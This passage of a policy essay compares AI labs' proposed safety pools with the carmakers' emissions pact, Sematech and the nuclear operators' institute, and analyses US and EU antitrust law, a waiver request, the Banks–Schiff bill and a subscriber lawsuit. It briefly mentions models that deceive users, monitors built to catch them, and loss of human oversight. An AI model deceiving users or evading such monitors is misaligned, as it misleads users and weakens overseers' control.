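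- In 1961 the companies agreed not to install positive crankcase ventilation outside California until the 1963 models. This device feeds unburned gases back into the engine. The states alleged that it could have gone into 1962 models nationwide, and that at least some manufacturers were willing to install it.
- In late 1962 and 1963 they agreed to delay an improved version that California's regulator intended to make compulsory.
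- They appraised outsiders' patents jointly, and required any outsider who licensed one of them to give the rest equally good terms.
- They agreed to limit publicity about their research.

The crankcase device cost car buyers only $5 to $10, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a news report on the government's suit. The government also alleged that executives had falsely claimed it was technologically impossible to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. It said the carmakers eventually fitted them only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers rejected the systems of two of these companies, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and used their own.

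The charge about patents matters because an inventor normally gets a fair price by making buyers compete, which isn't possible when dealing with all the carmakers at once. According to the memo, the carmakers' failure to buy outside devices, some of which had cost millions of dollars to produce, had discouraged independent companies from doing further research.

### The defence and the settlement

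The companies replied that they had started cooperating because California asked them to act, before any law regulated exhaust. General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), filed jointly with the other defendants, points out that the industry needed a common way to measure emissions and that the patent agreement was open to others. It also says that the companies fitted crankcase controls voluntarily, on 1961 models in California and 1963 models elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the states' complaint, because the companies could have acted before the law required it and still have been a year later than necessary. *Time* also noted that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

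Before the suit, a grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment, although the memo recommended criminal charges. The government brought a civil case instead and settled it after eight months of negotiation. States and cities objected because they wanted a judgment or an admission of liability to support their own claims for triple damages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies refused to admit anything. The judge approved the settlement in autumn 1969, observing that the government's case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory".

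This settlement, a consent decree, barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed not to renew it. Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set that agreement aside because the department had not followed the procedure for explaining the change and taking public comments. The replacement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), allowed lawful joint research but banned any agreement to postpone installing emission controls. If companies agreed to limit publicity or to value outsiders' patents jointly, they had to file a copy of the agreement with the government. The companies also had to license the pool's old patents to anyone, free of royalties.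 The judgment expired after five years.

### What no court decided

Real dismissed the states' own lawsuits in 1973, even though he assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices that were ready or nearly ready. The plaintiffs had conceded that their case didn't depend on proving any specific delay in development. Real reasoned that the smog came from the cars, which the companies had sold in full competition, and that antitrust law could only restore competition. An appeals court agreed. The harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", in the words quoted by Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). So no court ruled on whether the companies had agreed to delay, and none estimated how much cleaner the air would otherwise have been.

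A prosecutor chose the evidence in the memo, and some of it can be read innocently. In January 1965, for example, an internal paper at the association opposed fitting exhaust controls nationwide without more convincing evidence that they were necessary. That may have been stalling or honest doubt that other cities had the same problem as Los Angeles. The memo is much better evidence of motive than of how much delay there was.

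It is also unclear how much competition would have achieved. Even without the pool, each carmaker would have had customers who didn't want to pay for cleaner exhaust. If the allegations are true, the pool's main harm was probably that it kept any one manufacturer from acting first. If one company had fitted the device nationwide in 1962, the others would have found it hard to say they couldn't. Real rejected the states' legal theory, but he called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular" and wrote that individual companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends.

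A safety pool among AI labs could go wrong in the same way. Suppose labs A, B and C jointly develop a monitor that catches a model deceiving its users, but running it slows every answer. If each lab may adopt the monitor when it likes, one of them might do so to win over a cautious customer or a regulator. If all three must agree first, the most reluctant lab decides when any of them can adopt it, even though the shared research is the same.

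### Sematech

Fourteen leading American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called Sematech in 1987, alarmed by their shrinking share of the market. The federal government contributed $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it.

Sematech worked on how to manufacture chips, while its members went on designing and selling their own. Members were reluctant to share their best production methods even inside the consortium, so it moved away from an early plan to develop complete manufacturing processes and towards improving the machines they all bought from outside suppliers. These improvements were easier to share because a better machine helped every member and revealed little about how any one of them used it. The shift fits an earlier finding by Irwin and Klenow, reported in their paper *Sematech* (1996), that most of what a chipmaker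 learns from production stays inside the firm, though a significant fraction reaches others.

Sematech also had a foreclosure problem. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress, a smaller chipmaker, complained that public money was helping his larger rivals and that they got the new equipment first.

Economists have used Sematech to study whether a research pool makes its members do more research or less. Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two hypotheses in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. The "commitment" hypothesis is that joining obliges a firm to pay for widely useful research it would otherwise neglect, so members' spending should rise. The "sharing" hypothesis is that joining saves a firm from repeating other members' work, so spending should fall. Only the first gives the government a good reason to pay, since firms that save money by sharing should be willing to fund the pool themselves.

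Irwin and Klenow used company accounts from 1971 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and other American chipmakers. They estimated that membership cut a firm's research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year across all members. They took this as support for sharing. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant, so it could be partly chance. The members were also unusually large, and other things may have changed for them in those years.

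Even if the fall is real, it has two possible explanations. Suppose each of two firms spends 100 on research, and 30 of that goes to work the other is also doing. If they do the common work once and split the bill, each spends 85 and they learn as much as before. But if they agree to compete less, and each drops 15 of work that nobody else is doing, each also spends 85 and they learn less. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the results, which for a safety pool would be tests that catch dangerous behaviour and safeguards that labs install.

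Two facts suggest that Sematech's members were saving money rather than cutting back on innovation. They faced strong Japanese competitors outside the consortium, so they would have lost customers if they had agreed to innovate less. They also kept the consortium going with their own money after federal funding ended in 1996, as Irwin and Klenow's sharing hypothesis predicts. But in 1992, as supporters pushed to extend the funding for another five years, Reason's *Dram Scam* called Sematech's record a warning rather than a model.

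The difference between Sematech and the carmakers has more to do with incentives than with how much the members shared. Better equipment made chips cheaper to produce, so every Sematech member wanted it installed quickly. A carmaker gained nothing from fitting a pollution device. Members of an AI pool would have incentives like Sematech's for capability research and like the carmakers' for much safety research.

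### Testing whether research ventures help firms collude

One consortium can't show how often joint research leads to higher prices, so economists have looked for a general pattern in the hundreds of ventures that American firms have registered with the government under the statute on joint research.

Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2010), used a change in cartel policy to test whether firms join research ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member of a cartel that confessed before an investigation had started. This made cartels riskier, because any member could now turn in the rest and go free. The policy didn't change the scientific benefits of joint research, so if firms joined ventures only for the research, it shouldn't have affected how many joined.

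Goeree and Helland used company accounts and data on research joint ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 to estimate how likely each firm was to join one. After the US changed its leniency policy for cartel members in 1993, that probability fell by 34% for telecommunications firms, 33% for computer and semiconductor makers, and 27% for oil refiners. These effects are large, but they don't mean that a third of the ventures were cartels. The policy applied to every firm at once, so other changes in those industries around 1993 could explain some of the fall. Some honest firms may also have become more nervous about meeting their rivals.

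In *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts used members' market shares to look for collusion. Research that lowers members' costs lets them take customers from outsiders. When members collude, they hold back output and outsiders fill part of the gap, so a fall in members' share points to collusion.

In the market from the earlier example, price is 80 minus total output, and three firms each start with a unit cost of 20. Two of them form a venture and the third stays outside.

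| What the two members do | Price | Members' combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 67% |
| Cut their unit cost to 14 through research | 32 | 75% |
| Collude on output, with no saving in cost | 40 | 50% |
| Cut their unit cost to 14 and collude | 38 | 57% |

In the last row, the research is real, but customers still pay more than before the venture. The members' share falls below 67% exactly when the price rises above 35. If research brought their unit cost below 5, colluding members could still gain share, but customers would pay less than they did at the start. The test therefore misses some collusion, but none that leaves customers worse off.

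Duso and colleagues applied this idea to registered ventures, accounting for differences between firms that join ventures and firms that don't. The suspicious cases were large networks of direct competitors in which the same firms belonged to several ventures at once. Ventures between firms that didn't compete with each other seemed to make their members more efficient.

That finding raises a concern about a compute pool among the leading AI labs, because they compete directly and already have several ties. Those ties are much narrower than joint product research, so the comparison doesn't show that the labs collude. But it does suggest judging a new pool together with its members' existing ties. The market-share test also wouldn't work for a pool that every lab joined, because there would be no outside lab to gain customers.

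### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies have shared sensitive safety information for decades. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

INPO collects reports of failures and near misses, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends the lessons to all its members. It also sends teams, which include staff borrowed from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the other companies' chief executives, so a manager whose plant does badly has to face a room of peers who know it.

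Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against every nuclear company. That shared fear gave careful companies a reason to police careless ones, but it was not enough without outside pressure. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives left. The industry's insurer added financial pressure by considering INPO's grades when it set premiums.

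Reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the following decades. Regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is weaker evidence that fierce rivals will share safety information. When it started, most of its members sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by regulators, so a company lost no customers by telling the others about a faulty valve. INPO did survive when wholesale electricity became competitive in the 1990s, which suggests that rivals can keep sharing safety information once they have the habit and face outside pressure. But an AI lab's failure report may also reveal what its next model can do, which would be more useful to a competitor than most reports about valves were.

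### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI is closest to the car industry in its number of firms. Three labs lead the current talks on AI safety, while the 1969 car industry case had four companies as its main defendants and named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. A small group can agree on a joint project more easily than Sematech's 14 members could. It can also agree more easily to delay together, and notice sooner if a member breaks that agreement.

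AI changes much faster than cars did. In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the US Department of Justice*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that this makes joint research safer for competition. He thinks market shares in such a field are a poor guide to who will win, and that cooperation may later make firms compete harder. These are good reasons to expect that a pool's power over prices wouldn't last, provided followers can still get chips. Abbott also worries that legal uncertainty will stop useful projects from starting.

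The speed of antitrust enforcement is much less reassuring about safety. The government sued the carmakers about seven years after the alleged crankcase delay, and the grand jury's investigation alone took 18 months, as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's baseline. A court could still have ordered cleaner cars in 1969, but it could do little about a safeguard that AI labs had postponed until after a catastrophe.

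Outsiders to the car industry had little hope of building cars, but according to the government, they forced the carmakers to act by developing exhaust devices that showed the technology worked. Independent evaluators and smaller labs could put similar pressure on AI companies by showing that safeguards work, but they would need access to frontier models and enough compute to test their methods. A pool that took in most of the available safety researchers, or didn't share its test models, would weaken that pressure without affecting prices.

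The most important difference may be whether buyers can judge safety. Askell and colleagues think buyers can't tell how safe a complex model is. But Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies and cite the damage to Facebook from the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data. Each view is probably right about a different kind of danger. A bank can see that a chatbot leaks its customers' details and will pay for one that doesn't, but it can't easily see whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon and may not pay much to prevent it.

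Labs already compete on safety where buyers can see the difference, and a pool that agreed on a common level of protection would remove a reason to do better. For most catastrophic risks, buyers can't see the difference, which puts labs in the same position as the carmakers. A pool would then reduce competition less, but no customers would complain if a safeguard went unused. The pool could find good safeguards and still do little to reduce the danger, unless a regulator, an insurer or a member free to act alone gave the labs a reason to install them.

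## What competition law allows, and whether labs need an exemption

The government sued over the carmakers' agreement more than 13 years after it was made. AI labs would want to know whether a pool is legal before they build one. In the United States, that depends mainly on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to agreements that restrain competition unreasonably.

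A plaintiff has to prove an agreement under Section 1, so a lab that decides by itself to delay a model doesn't violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and the department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue, but businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, as Felstead points out, and they collect three times their losses if they win. Even if federal officials promise not to sue labs, states and private plaintiffs still can.

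### How courts sort agreements between rivals

Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects. The rule covers competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less. They can't defend themselves by showing that they had good reasons or that customers weren't harmed.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

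1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation.
2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have made alone.
3. The plaintiff shows that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that a lawful joint project reasonably needs to work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers built neighbouring stores on a shared site, and each promised not to sell the other's kind of goods there. By itself, that promise would have divided a market. But neither retailer would have shared the site with a direct competitor, so the appeals court applied the rule of reason. In a safety pool, a rule against leaking another member's unreleased model would probably count as ancillary,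 but one against undercutting another member's prices wouldn't, because joint safety tests work just as well without it.

| Arrangement | Likely legal test | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pool | Rule of reason | Exchanging prices or release plans, or agreeing to hold back safeguards |
| Shared-research pool | Rule of reason | Agreeing to do less research, or shutting out rivals that need the findings |
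| Full pool | Merger law | The loss of competition between the members |
| Agreement to slow down | Possibly the per se rule | The agreement itself |

The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts labs that agree to slow capability development with labs that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timelines. The second arrangement is a safety pool, and Felstead thinks most such collaboration would probably survive a legal challenge. A shared-research pool carries more legal risk because it covers what the labs compete over.

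OpenAI's charter shows how one company's commitment could become an agreement between companies. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but the project would presumably have to accept its help. Felstead thinks the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

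### Whether safety counts as a benefit

Labs would want to argue in court that their agreement made a catastrophe less likely. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so the association couldn't argue that competition was too dangerous for its industry.

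In the earlier example of two firms that jointly cut their research, a court following the engineers' case would count the loss to customers but not any reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The labs could therefore lose even if the economic case for their agreement were overwhelming.

Labs could still present safety as something customers want. A chatbot that leaks less of its users' data is a better product, which is an ordinary benefit to competition. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risks that buyers can't see.

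Courts have occasionally taken a broader view. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court told a trial judge to consider whether an agreement on financial aid among leading universities had opened them to poorer students. But the universities could also describe that benefit as giving students more choice. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but no court has tested that idea.

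A safety pool may not need an exemption. If labs jointly test their models for deception but set their own prices and release dates, a plaintiff will struggle to show any harm to competition, and the court won't have to decide whether safety could outweigh that harm. An agreement to slow development, however, harms competition by design, and safety is its only justification.

### Four ways to pause

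Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett devised the scheme described earlier, in which labs stop developing a type of model when one of them fails a safety test. They propose four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

- Voluntary pausing. Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little risk because the labs haven't agreed to anything.
- A pausing agreement. The labs sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures to each other and stop. A court could treat this as a plain restriction of output and condemn it per se.
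- A mutual auditor. Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them to stop if one fails. Independent, objective tests make this easier to defend, but one lab's failure still holds back another lab's product.
- A legal requirement. Labs that pause because the law orders them to don't violate antitrust law.

Felstead's most troubling point is that commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold but also help prove that competitors have an agreement.

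Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms may hold back when they can watch each other, which suggests a partial way around this. American courts don't treat watching each other as an agreement by itself. If each lab separately hired evaluators who published their findings, its rivals could follow its progress without a contract between them. But if the labs agreed to exchange the reports to keep to the same pace, a plaintiff could point to that agreement.

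The first step in Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing frontier development is to place independent evaluators inside each company. Holland & Knight note that this doesn't require competitors to coordinate, and Anthropic committed to it alone. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on development. The legal risk would come from those limits, which could cover training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

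### The statute on joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint projects from the harshest antitrust penalties. Congress passed it for research in 1984 and extended it to production in 1993. It covers ventures that run experiments, build and test prototypes, or exchange research information. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, even if its members have not notified the government.

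If members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year each, and a court finds that an unlawful practice within the pool made the service 5% less valuable. The subscribers have lost $120 million a year. For one year of losses, labs that had not notified the agencies would owe $360 million, and the court could make any one of them pay it all. Notification would reduce the total to $120 million, before interest and legal fees. A venture that wins its case can also sometimes recover its own legal costs.

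The statute excludes several things a pool might want to do:

- exchanging information about costs, prices or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require;
- restricting how members market or provide their products, which would include agreed release dates;
- dividing up a market;
- requiring members to share inventions they made outside the venture, or restricting their other research, unless this is reasonably needed to protect the venture's secrets.

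These activities aren't automatically illegal, but labs that engage in them lose the statute's protection for them.

A safety pool fits the statute well. Felstead thinks joint design of safety tests and exchange of technical benchmarks would probably qualify. A shared-research pool fits less well, because the statute covers exchanges of research information but may not cover a rule that forces each lab to hand over discoveries from its own separate work. The pool may need that rule most, since in Gan's model sharing removes the reason to race only if labs don't hold back their best findings.

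Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) objects that formal contracts often don't suit a fast-moving field. The statute protects people who are "making or performing a contract", so it may not cover a researcher who calls a counterpart at another lab about a new flaw. This objection is reasonable for urgent warnings but much weaker for a compute pool, because no lab would lend a tenth of its chips without a contract.

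### Withdrawn guidelines and slow letters

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful. One covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The zones didn't protect agreements that were illegal per se.

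Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs. That seems right for capability research. A pool of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would leave Meta and SpaceXAI as two large American alternatives. The required third alternative would have to be a follower such as DeepSeek, and the agencies would have had to accept a lab several months behind as a close substitute. A safety pool would have had a stronger case, because more independent teams, including universities and evaluators, do safety research. But few of those teams have frontier compute, and the agencies might not have counted the rest.

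The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Two FTC commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission. In 2026 the agencies asked the public about a replacement, and several organisations urged them to cover AI safety in it. By September the Justice Department was considering guidance on the subject, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance in November.

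Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan without waiting for new guidelines. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it can't say, or that it would sue if the companies went ahead. A favourable letter reflects only the department's present intentions and doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs, although a court may find its reasoning persuasive.

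These letters often take months, according to Just Security. The agencies have worked faster in an emergency. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. That July the department cleared a plan by Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and four other drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, but not about prices. A wait of a few months is tolerable for a compute pool that may run for years, but far too long for a warning about a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately.

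Cybersecurity offers a precedent for protecting faster exchanges. In 2014 the agencies found that lawyers had made companies nervous about sharing information on cyber threats, and issued a statement that antitrust law shouldn't prevent it. Twenty months later, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempted private companies from antitrust law when they share threat information, defensive measures or related help for cybersecurity purposes. Sharing the signature of an attack, for example, can protect everyone without revealing when a company will release its next product. That is harder to ensure when labs discuss a new model's capabilities.

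### The European rules

Labs with European customers must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but allows those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

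A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competing companies qualify if their combined share is no more than 25% of the markets for the products or technologies that the research could improve or replace. Every member must also have full access to the final results. Companies lose the whole exemption if they fix prices or ban each other from independent research in unrelated fields. Three leading labs could easily exceed 25% if the market were defined as frontier models. They would then have to show that their agreement met the four conditions.

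Market shares are a poor guide to competition in research on products that don't exist yet. The European Commission originally proposed to exempt agreements between companies competing in innovation only if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside the agreement, much as the American guidelines had done. It dropped that requirement from the final regulation, and authorities can instead withdraw the exemption from an agreement that substantially restricts competition in innovation. Members of a shared-research pool would therefore have less certainty than they might expect from an automatic exemption.

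The European Commission has been more willing than American courts to count benefits to the public. In 1999 it let washing machine makers that together held most of the European market agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the reduction in pollution as a benefit, but buyers also saved enough on electricity to make up for higher prices. Labs that agreed to slow down would find it hard to show that their customers gained in a similar way.

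In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies were allowed to discuss the technology but not to agree to limit its use. A safety pool that limited its members' safeguards would face the same problem in Europe, even if Congress had exempted it from US antitrust law.

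### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the labs or at least let them talk. He wrote that this would require the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

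The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Labs can probably test models and exchange warnings without an exemption, as Altman suggests, and still need one before they agree on how fast to develop AI, as Amodei fears. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

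Current and former antitrust officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, meaning the leading labs could use both to keep rivals out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law could accommodate safety work and said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws cover dangerous or untested products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, said genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

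Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That may be true of one company's chatbot, but it doesn't address Gan's point that each lab ignores part of the danger its speed creates for others. Ferguson's objection is stronger. PYMNTS reports that smaller technology companies also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. A waiver that let labs agree on common limits could do a lot to keep smaller companies out, especially if large labs could meet those limits more easily. That risk would be small if the waiver covered only the exchange of test results.

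In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) reported a similar preference among a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and many favoured guidance or prompt business review letters. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another warned that if regulators weighed safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals too. The Chamber quoted the experts anonymously and gave no count, so the panel is useful for its arguments but not as a survey of the profession.

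Even a sympathetic administration can't waive competition law on its own. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. Government mediation would therefore make a federal lawsuit less likely but wouldn't stop private ones. The White House accord on AI calls for each signatory to set up its own controls and hire its own auditor, which doesn't require an agreement on output. If the signatories used their meetings to agree on a common pace, the accord wouldn't protect them.

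The Defense Production Act gives the US government a power that comes close to what Amodei wants. The government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic. A safety pool focused on cyberattacks or weapons might qualify, but a general slowdown of commercial AI would be much harder to justify as national defence.

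### What the Banks–Schiff bill would permit

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create an exemption for work on six kinds of AI risk. These are theft or misuse by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers, and vulnerability to unauthorised access.

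Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance for the exclusive purpose of dealing with one of these risks. Assistance includes hardware, data and personnel, so the exemption would cover labs that lend chips and staff to a safety pool. "Exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the work to serve other purposes, so a shared-research pool would qualify only if security were the purpose of nearly everything it did. Each lab that receives help would also have to use it for security and have reasonable controls on other uses. A pool whose findings also made models more capable could therefore have trouble staying within the exemption.

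The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI development, training or release. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed limits, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. The bill sets no maximum length for these agreements. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller labs might never learn what the leading labs had agreed.

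Senator Schiff's office, in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It says price-fixing, boycotts and market division would stay illegal. The bill's express statement on these practices covers exchanges of information and assistance but not agreements to delay. A price-fixing scheme should still fail the exclusive-purpose test, though Congress could easily remove the doubt.

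Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely for security, so someone could still sue them and they would have to defend the case. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove it, or if their agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. If neither applied, harm to competition wouldn't be enough to stop them. Just Security's article calls abuse "highly unlikely" under these safeguards, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal. The secrecy and the lack of a time limit make that confidence hard to share for agreements to delay.

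The sponsors introduced the bill in both houses on 23 July 2026. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August. Supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar exemption, which also covered coordinated delay, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but only in a draft of the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In November, the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should pass any exemption.

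### A lawsuit built on public statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

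*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance, and cites OpenAI's disclosure of its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, much as the Supreme Court held in the engineers' case. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

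The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that the companies agreed to do anything specific. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just rivals behaving alike. Executives can endorse an idea without promising to carry it out, and companies may lawfully lobby together for a change in the law. The private talks could do more damage to the companies' defense, but they were reportedly about safety, not the pace of development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that slower development cost subscribers money.

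As far as public reports show, the case hasn't moved beyond the complaint, so it gives no guidance yet on how a court would treat a slowdown, let alone a safety pool. But it shows that private plaintiffs will sue over safety coordination without waiting for the government.

The complaint also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accepted that reasoning, a lab that raised a legal doubt in public would be worse off than one that kept quiet. Labs would then have good reason to take their questions to the Justice Department before reaching any agreement.

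### What legal doubt deters

The best evidence that antitrust law discourages safety cooperation comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model. He said that the Forum's members had needed a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law to even have a conversation" about detecting distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security adds that employees of leading labs often say privately that company lawyers hold back cooperation.

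This testimony deserves weight because detection mostly involves exchanging technical information, which should be among the safest things for competitors to do. Countering distillation is legally harder. Labs might jointly refuse to serve a suspicious customer, which resembles a boycott, or jointly restrict access to new models, which resembles an agreement on output. The members may have avoided that conversation because the law is unclear, or because they could see that it might prohibit such steps.

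But legal doubt hasn't prevented safety cooperation altogether. The Forum's members signed their agreement to exchange warnings in 2025, after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and the three leading labs held their safety talks in 2026 without an exemption. Labs also have other reasons not to cooperate. They guard their secrets and are short of chips, and it is more comfortable to cite legal advice than to admit they don't want to help a competitor.

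The argument that legal doubt stops labs from pooling safety compute is weak. Such a pool needs a contract anyway, so it can use the joint-research statute, and its members have time to ask for a business review letter. Doubt is probably a bigger obstacle to quick, informal exchanges between researchers, which are valuable and hard to fit into either procedure. It most discourages agreements on the pace of development, where lawyers have good reason to be cautious.

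Congress could therefore split the Banks–Schiff bill in two. The exemption for information and assistance would make warnings easier to exchange and give smaller labs without large legal departments more confidence to join a safety pool. Permission to coordinate delays needs a stronger case and stricter conditions, including public notice, an end date and approval by someone other than the labs. Meanwhile, labs that blame antitrust law for the lack of a safety pool could send the Justice Department a written plan for one that leaves prices, research budgets and release dates to each lab. If the department refused to clear it, their complaint would be much more convincing.

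## Rules that could keep a pool from becoming a cartel

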